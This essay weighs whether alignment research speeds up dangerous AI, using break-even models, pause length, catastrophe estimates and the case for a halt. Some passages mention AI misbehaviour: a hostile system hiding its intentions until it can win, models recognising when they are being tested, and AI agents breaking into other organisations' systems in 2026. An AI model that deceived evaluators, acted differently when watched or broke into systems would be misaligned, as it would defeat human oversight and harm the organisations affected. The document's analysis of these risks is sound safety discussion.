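In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it. He also argues that a small change in the length of the pause probably matters more than an equally small change in when the system arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that a month of safety work during the pause is worth ten ordinary months. Researchers then lose one ordinary month of work if the system arrives a month sooner and the pause is unchanged, but ten if the pause is a month shorter. A project that brought the system forward by a month would therefore produce a net gain in safety work if it also lengthened the pause by more than three days.

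Bostrom's model assumes somebody can decide to pause at the critical moment, with rivals close behind, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. He also considers only the interests of people alive today. Delay does a lot of harm in his model because about 170,000 people die every day and an aligned superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. People who give a lot of weight to future generations would usually accept longer delays for the same gain in safety.

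If safety work is worth most near the end, then losing time near the end does the most harm. Defenders who use this argument to excuse early spillover therefore have to worry more about late spillover. The damage depends on whether a project raises capabilities once or makes them grow faster. Suppose again that capability doubles every year and an alignment project raises it once by 5%, which brings dangerous AI forward by 26 days. Each later doubling still takes a year, so researchers have as long as before with nearly dangerous systems, and the 26 days they lose come from earlier, when safety work is worth less. But if the project makes growth permanently 5% faster, a final period that would have lasted twelve months becomes about 17 days shorter, and researchers lose that time when their work is worth most.

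*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes an extreme case in which a race makes AI development twice as fast. Researchers then have half as long to work with systems at each level of capability, so they learn less at every level, including the last. Even if more capable systems help with alignment, researchers can still make less total progress before dangerous AI arrives than they would have without the race.

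This makes RLHF's direct contribution to capabilities look less harmful than the researcher-year count suggested, at least if the value of safety work depends more on the available systems than on how many people the field has trained. It makes the race that followed ChatGPT look more harmful. It also means that Christiano's defence of his early work doesn't automatically apply to a project today. A small speedup in 2017 took away days when nobody had a dangerous system to study. In 2026, OpenAI's agents have broken into other organisations' systems, and a similar speedup may take away some of the time that defenders say is most valuable.

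The useful period could still grow if safety-minded developers kept their products close to what was technically possible, leaving less room for a sudden jump. A commenter under Soares's post thought the time that mattered most was between understanding the basic form of human-level AI and reaching superintelligence, and guessed that each doubling of it would be worth 0.5–1% of the value of the future. Another asked why alignment-minded capabilities research would lengthen this period instead of making both events happen sooner. That is the right question to ask of any project defended this way, and people rarely answer it with evidence. A third thought the period was probably negative, because people would build superintelligence before they understood what it was made of.

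### When AI does the research

Automation could weaken Soares's objection by making serial research faster. An AI that thinks 25 times as fast as a person could do 25 years of thinking in one year. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith considers automated alignment research very important because human researchers are too few and too slow. He adds that the amount of time the AI systems have still matters.

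How much automation speeds up research depends on what takes the time. Faster thinking helps a lot with a theoretical problem that needs a long chain of thought, but less when the next step depends on a three-month training run. It may also take years for people to understand a new theory well enough to trust it with their lives, and they may have to trust the AI that produced it instead.

Automation also makes lost time matter more. If AI researchers think 25 times as fast as people, losing a week at the end means losing 25 weeks of thinking at human speed. If the automated field does as much safety work as 100,000 people, a project that adds ten researcher-years today would lose as many as it adds by hastening dangerous AI by about 53 minutes.

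That figure undervalues some projects, because early work can make later work more productive. Suppose a project makes the automated field 0.1% more productive for one year. That adds 100 researcher-years, so the project breaks even at about nine hours. If it raises productivity by 1%, it breaks even at three and a half days. Research on making automated alignment researchers reliable is therefore more likely to be a good trade than research that automated systems could easily repeat later. Carlsmith also singles out making those systems safe as a reason to continue technical work, even for people who expect alignment to be difficult.

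One commenter under Soares's post imagined "alignment escape velocity", in which researchers align each generation of AI well enough for it to help align the next. This wouldn't require a complete theory in advance, but alignment would have to stay ahead at every step, so a large total amount of safety research wouldn't be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a model of Carlsmith's with the same structure, in which a developer is safe only while the level of capability it can handle safely is above the level it has reached. Suppose it can safely handle level 50 and has reached 45. A project that raises the safe level to 52 and the actual level to 46 widens the margin from five to six. But if a competitor responds to the project by starting a race, and the developer jumps to 55 to keep up, it is above the safe level even with the project's help.

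Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much safety research measures danger, for instance by testing whether a model can deceive people or has goals its developers didn't intend. These results are worth much less if the developer can't realistically stop when they are bad. Spillover can therefore reduce $r$ as well as increase $d$. Better tests for hidden goals may be worth many researcher-years to a company with a comfortable lead, but very little if the tests also help its product sell and a rival catches up.

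## What does a high catastrophe estimate change?

People who think AI will probably kill everyone tend to want a halt, and some of them also think alignment research has become a waste of time or even harmful. A high catastrophe estimate is a good reason to want a halt, but a much weaker reason to think the research does harm. Someone who expects research to achieve little usually also has to expect that losing research time would do little harm.

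### Who gives high estimates?

The best-known high estimate is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem*, which reports that MIRI's research leadership would put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Most people who worry about AI give lower figures. *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, an older blog post, lists Paul Christiano at 10–20%, the average person working on alignment at about 30%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, above 90%. Some people give different numbers on different occasions. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said he would tell governments there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, but he has also put the risk at more than 50%.

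MIRI's figure is the risk if governments do little. Someone who thinks a halt is 10% likely, and that the risk is 95% without a halt and 20% with one, has an overall estimate of 87.5%.

MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme on alignment would find a solution that doesn't kill everyone. This is partly because few experts can recognise a bad proposal, everyone else has strong incentives to oversell their own, and the programme's leaders might have to begin by rejecting every proposal they received. MIRI thinks the problem could easily take several generations of researchers. It therefore wants a worldwide ban on building superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. As a first step, it wants an "off switch", a system for tracking the relevant hardware and keeping advanced AI work in a limited number of monitored places.

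This is mostly a claim that research won't succeed in time. MIRI comes closer to saying alignment work does harm when it complains that companies' efforts often seem to be a fig leaf to ward off regulation.

Other advocates of slowing down have more faith in research. According to Axios' *First look*, the AI Futures Project proposed in July 2026 that the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the proposal, said the delay would give society more time to solve the problems that superintelligence raises.

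### Why the number doesn't settle the question

By the break-even condition, a project helps if the researcher-years it adds, $r$, exceed those the field loses, $Fd$, when dangerous AI arrives $d$ years sooner. The catastrophe estimate doesn't appear in this condition. We can put it in by supposing that each researcher-year raises the chance of survival by some amount $k$. The project then changes the chance of survival by

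$$\Delta S = k\,(r - Fd)$$

An optimist might value each researcher-year a hundred times as much as a pessimist does, but the project still breaks even at the same speedup for both. Both should support it if it adds more researcher-years than the field loses and oppose it if it adds fewer.

So a pessimist can't say that research is nearly worthless and also that losing a few days of it is a disaster. But extra time has other benefits, and the catastrophe estimate does matter for these. People live longer if the catastrophe comes later, and governments have longer to agree on a halt.

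### Less from research, more from a halt

Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) responds to Yudkowsky's long list of reasons to expect doom. Christiano advises people who think things look doomed to maximise the log odds of success, instead of working as if they lived in an unlikely world where alignment is easy. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 5% chance of success is odds of 1 to 19. Improving those odds by 10% makes them 1.1 to 19, a 5.47% chance.

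Suppose a team of researchers could raise the odds of survival by a tenth, whatever they were to begin with. If the team worked for a halt instead, it could make a halt half a percentage point more likely. A halt would remove nine-tenths of the risk. These figures are invented to show how the comparison changes with the estimated risk of catastrophe.

| Catastrophe estimate without a halt | Survival chance added by research | Survival chance added by working for a halt |
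|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.83 points | 0.05 points |
| 50% | 2.38 points | 0.23 points |
| 90% | 0.89 points | 0.41 points |
| 95% | 0.47 points | 0.43 points |
| 99% | 0.10 points | 0.45 points |

Research adds most when the outcome is most uncertain, while a halt becomes more valuable as the risk rises. In this example, working for a halt becomes the better choice at a risk just above 95%. If the team were four times as good at bringing about a halt, working for one would also be better at 90%, but not at 50%. The estimate can therefore change what someone ought to work on. But research adds something in every row, so choosing to work for a halt doesn't imply that research does harm.

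A high estimate also makes losing time more harmful, because a halt might have been achieved in that time. Suppose each extra year before dangerous AI arrives makes a halt two percentage points more likely. Losing a week then makes a halt about 0.04 points less likely. If a halt would cut the risk from 95% to 20%, the lost week lowers the chance of survival by 0.029 points. If a halt would only cut the risk from 10% to 5%, the week lowers it by 0.002 points. A project with a small benefit could therefore be worthwhile by an optimist's estimate but not by a pessimist's, even if they agreed about $r$ and $d$.

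I think this is the best argument critics can draw from a high estimate, but the loss is still small for a project that achieves a lot. At an estimate of 95%, the team in the table adds 0.47 points, so it could bring dangerous AI forward by about 16 weeks before the lost chance of a halt cancelled the gain.

MIRI's belief that alignment may take generations similarly makes time more valuable. Losing a week hardly affects whether researchers finish such long serial work. It matters mainly because the week might have helped bring about a halt lasting decades. Someone who thinks alignment needs 50 years and that no halt is possible therefore has very little reason to worry that alignment research hastens dangerous AI.

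A high estimate could also make a halt easier to achieve if rivals shared it. Carlsmith imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. The risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the other one does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the other country is going to rush, you have a reason to rush too. But if it holds back, rushing adds 40 points of risk, and most governments would think winning wasn't worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating if it trusts the other to do the same. If the three risks were 5%, 6% and 1%, rushing alone would add only four points, and a government might accept that. Carlsmith warns that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush whatever its rival does, so a high estimate on one side isn't enough.

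### If doom is otherwise certain

Suppose catastrophe is certain unless alignment research prevents it, and a project brings the date forward by a week. If the project fails, everyone alive loses a week of life. To judge whether the project is worth that risk, we need to know how much longer people would live without the catastrophe. Bostrom uses 40 years for the average person, rounding the difference between global life expectancy at birth (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30).

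If the project raises the chance of survival by $x$, the average person gains $40x$ years, so the project breaks even when

$$40x = \tfrac{1}{52}, \quad\text{so}\quad x \approx 0.0005$$

That is about 0.05 percentage points. Across eight billion people, the lost week adds up to about 154 million years of life, and an extra 0.05 points of survival chance would, on average, give back just as many.

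By the same calculation, RLHF would have to improve humanity's chances by at least 0.03 percentage points to justify the four-day speedup that Christiano's guess about his own early work allows. To justify Habryka's lower figure of eight weeks for ChatGPT, it would have to improve them by at least 0.38 points. On these terms, someone who thinks RLHF improved humanity's chances by 0.5 points should accept either speedup, while someone who thinks it improved them by 0.01 points should reject both.

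The 40-year figure is probably too low, because Bostrom thinks a successful superintelligence could give people a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. In that case, a gain of 0.0014 percentage points would make up for the lost week. An even smaller gain would be enough if we also counted people born later.

The shortening of present lives is therefore a small part of the case against haste. A critic who thinks a week's speedup does serious harm must believe that the week would have raised the chance of survival, by allowing more research or making a halt more likely. If we count only 40 years of life per person, the lost chance of survival outweighs the shortening of present lives when an extra year would have raised that chance by more than 2.5 percentage points. If we count 1,400 years per person, the threshold falls to 0.07 points.

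But if doom is certain, the extra week can't raise the chance of survival, and all that is lost is the week itself. Research that hastens the catastrophe then does harm, unless its other benefits make up for the lost time. This is the only case in which a high estimate alone comes close to supporting the strongest version of the critics' claim, and it still wouldn't apply to research without spillover. Even MIRI doesn't think doom is certain, because it thinks a strong enough policy response could avert catastrophe.

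### A climb to Armageddon?

Another argument is that safety work is harmful even when it delays disaster. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) ask us in *AI Safety* to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. From four feet she would break a few bones, but from much higher she could die, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

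The three philosophers think AI safety may be similar. Their argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen. They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. If we provide safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
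4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things go worse.

If all four are true, we shouldn't provide safety measures for AI. Cappelen and his colleagues present this as a puzzle. The reasoning seems sound and they find the conclusion surprisingly hard to avoid, yet it is highly implausible. They don't apply the argument to every kind of safety measure. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous over time.

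Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies, which they call optimism, mitigation and holism. Optimists deny that failure is certain. To defend this, they have to show that safety can improve faster than danger grows, because having fewer disasters only delays the next one until AI is more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve this fast, partly because every safety mechanism depends on fallible people and devices. Near-perfect safety also gets harder and harder to achieve because it takes ever more precision, whereas doing damage takes none. They add that we can't rely on AI to strengthen safety as fast as it increases danger. Even if the two stayed balanced on average, danger would sometimes get ahead by chance, and the damage would be worse the later this happened.

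These points make failure more likely, but not certain. If the risk of failure stays at 10% a year, the chance of getting through 50 years is about 0.5%. But if it starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of never failing is about 81%. The argument holds only if the risk stops falling before it becomes very small. If that is 90% likely, there is still a 10% chance it won't happen. If an AI that never fails would be extremely valuable, even that chance could be worth pursuing.

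Mitigation means reducing the damage of a fall instead of preventing it, as a safety net would. Cappelen and his colleagues reply that mitigation depends on the same fallible people, that undoing damage is harder than causing it, and that nobody can bring back the dead. Mitigation may also make some failures happen much earlier and others much later, in which case the delayed failures add more damage than the early ones avoid. But they concede that some measures can both prevent falls and soften them. If the climber had handles to grab, she might fall from higher up and still be hurt less.

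Holists argue that a bad first failure might teach people enough to prevent worse ones, or that the benefits of AI might outweigh the eventual disaster. The philosophers answer that if safety makes one climb worse, it makes each later climb worse too. They also think the benefits are too speculative to gamble on, since an AI that could cure cancer could also create a horrific virus.

Their best example of holism is a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. Of course you should, even though the first attack will then be the much bigger one on the town. Premise 2 is false in this case, because saving the village makes the first disaster worse but the world better. The philosophers reply that nobody can be sure that an AI catastrophe is coming whatever we do. A smaller disaster might also make people more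 careful and so prevent a larger one.

Critics usually object to alignment research because AI that seems safe attracts funding, which speeds up progress and brings catastrophe closer. This objection has some force when catastrophe is certain. If it is ten years away, saving someone from an earlier accident gives them about ten more years of life, so safety work would have to save about 15 million people to make up for bringing the catastrophe forward by a week. But if the work also raised the chance of avoiding the catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points, it wouldn't need to save anyone from earlier accidents.

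The argument becomes much weaker if nothing can be worse than extinction. Cappelen and his colleagues accept that if there is a maximum amount of damage, their argument applies only up to the point at which a failure might cause it. They doubt that AI has such a limit, because it could enslave and torture people instead of killing them. Many people who fear extinction don't expect that, though. If the first failure would kill everyone, a safety measure that delays it by two years gives everyone two more years to live.

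This is close to MIRI's view of superintelligence. MIRI expects a hostile system to hide its intentions until it can win, so developers would have to solve many of the problems on the first critical try. The climbing argument is strongest for people who expect the first failure to be bad but survivable, so those with the highest estimates of catastrophe have less reason than others to accept it.

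The argument also depends on what people do after the first failure. If they carry on building more powerful AI, a small early disaster adds its deaths to those of the later one. Suppose the first failure without safety measures kills a million people, and there is then a chance $q$ that people stop for good. Otherwise all eight billion die. With safety measures there is no early failure, and there is a chance $s$ that the measures prevent the final one. Fewer people die without the measures if

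$$q - s > \frac{1\text{ million}}{8\text{ billion}} = 0.0125\%$$

The answer therefore depends almost entirely on whether a disaster is more likely to save humanity than safety work is. If safety work has no chance of preventing extinction, even a small chance that a disaster would frighten people into stopping makes the philosophers' conclusion correct by this count. If people wouldn't stop, $q$ is zero and the conclusion is wrong.

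We know very little about $q$. In 2019, Christiano was about 50–50 on whether humanity would rise to a new challenge with very large stakes, and the response to COVID made him less confident. The philosopher Toby Ord is more hopeful. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he thinks that if progress is gradual, people will be able to see the danger in existing systems, which makes an agreement between the United States and China not to build superintelligence more plausible than many assume. After AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, the response included short pauses, investigations and a voluntary accord. Those events fell far short of 10,000 deaths, so we can learn little from them about how governments would react to a real catastrophe.

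A larger disaster might also be more likely to make people stop developing dangerous AI. Suppose a failure that kills 10,000 people has a 5% chance of ending development, and one that kills 10 million has a 30% chance. If everyone dies when development continues, the expected deaths are about 7.6 billion in the first case and 5.6 billion in the second, so a safety measure that delays the first failure until it would be more deadly could save lives. Cappelen and his colleagues call this view somewhat naive but admit that they have no conclusive argument against it.

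Anyone who withholds a safety measure in the hope that a disaster will prompt action is accepting deaths for a response that may never come. Research that exposes dangerous behaviour in tests can provide some of the same warning without killing anyone. Such research is probably less persuasive than a disaster, but it led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Do the arguments justify 90%?

The reasoning above assumes the high estimates are right. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that powerful AI has a good chance of disempowering humanity, that there may be no clear warning, and that many alignment projects don't address the main difficulties. But he thinks Yudkowsky is much more confident than his arguments justify. Christiano thinks we mostly don't know how hard alignment is. Society has spent very little effort on it, and he doesn't think MIRI's failure to solve a problem is much evidence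 that nobody could.

Part of their disagreement is about whether researchers can learn from weaker systems. Christiano accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn a lot from experiments before then. He also expects AI to speed up alignment research well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. MIRI answers that giving someone power in a board game, while they know they are being watched, doesn't show whether they would abuse real power. On this view, a test in which an AI has no real chance to take over shows very little about what it would do if it had one.

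Events since 2022 give some support to both Christiano and MIRI. AI agents can now devise ways to fix known alignment failures in small models, much as Christiano expected. But models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, which is the kind of problem MIRI worries about. Christiano states most of his disagreements without arguing for them, so his post gives better reason to think 90% is too confident than to accept any particular lower number.

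If he is right that we mostly don't know, research can also show whether the problem is as hard as MIRI thinks. If good results lowered someone's estimate of catastrophe from 99% to 50%, further research would become much more valuable to them. Someone whose estimate rose instead would have a better case to put to governments for a halt.

### Rivals or complements?

The main reason to halt AI development is to gain time to make AI safe, so research is still needed during a halt. If AI becomes no safer in that time, the danger will be the same when the halt ends. Carlsmith supports serious efforts to restrain AI development but rejects giving up technical research to pursue them.

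Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it, considering only the life expectancy of people now alive. He assumes a successful launch would give them 1,400 years instead of 40, so launching increases their life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below about 97%. If a successful launch gave them only 60 years, the limit would be about 33%. Bostrom adds many complications to this simple model, and the 97% is not a level of risk he recommends.

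When the model allows a delay while safety improves, a high initial risk usually justifies a longer one, but the best delay also depends on how fast the risk falls. If it falls very quickly, a short delay is enough. If it falls very slowly, launching early is often best in the model because waiting gains so little, though with an extreme risk and almost no progress it is best never to launch. So two people who both put the initial risk at 99% could favour very different delays if they expect it to fall at different rates.

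Carlsmith considers it a glaring moral omission to ignore future generations, but he agrees that it matters how much each year of delay lowers the risk from AI. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he supposes a 0.1% yearly risk that some other catastrophe destroys humanity's future. On these figures, another year's delay is worth it if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on whether we count civilisation's survival or individual deaths. He thinks this would be easy for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

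Research helps determine how fast the risk falls during a halt. If it falls by one percentage point a year, a five-year halt removes five points. Doubling either the rate of progress or the length of the halt removes ten, and doubling both removes twenty. The more likely a halt is, the more there is to gain from having good researchers ready to use it.

How long a halt could last therefore matters a great deal. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of the leading developer's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Progress would probably be slower during a halt, but it would be hard to verify that nobody was secretly improving the methods. Carlsmith thinks a large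 coalition could prevent dangerous AI for at least a few years, but is much less confident about decades.

Carlsmith accepts that people who are highly confident that only a ban lasting decades can save humanity have more reason to focus on a ban. Yudkowsky and Soares hold something like this view. They want to use the time to make some people more intelligent so that those people can solve alignment. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade, and the enhanced researchers might still have to work on real AI systems.

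Alignment research can also undermine a halt if progress reassures politicians, as Dai fears, and spillover can shorten one. If safety research on real systems led to better training methods, so that the computing power required fell by half every seven months instead of eight, the rogue project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up about three months sooner. That is a good reason to control which experiments people run during a halt and who sees the results. It would justify stopping research altogether only if the research gained less safety than the three months would.

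People and money also can't move freely between alignment research and work for a halt. An engineer who is good at finding faults in models may be a poor diplomat, and a company that pays for alignment research won't usually pay the same people to campaign to shut the company down. In the earlier example with a 99% estimate, working for a halt added 0.45 points and research added 0.10. If the researchers were only a fifth as effective at policy work as that example assumed, their work for a halt would add 0.09 points, so they should stay in research even at 99%.

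Carlsmith similarly thinks the low chance of achieving a halt is a poor reason not to try, because what matters is how much an extra person can change that chance compared with what they could achieve elsewhere. For a foundation choosing between grants, or a student choosing a career, a high catastrophe estimate could reasonably tip the decision towards working for a halt. An experienced alignment researcher would give up more by switching. If the researcher's only realistic alternative is a job making models more capable, a high estimate is a reason to stay in alignment research.
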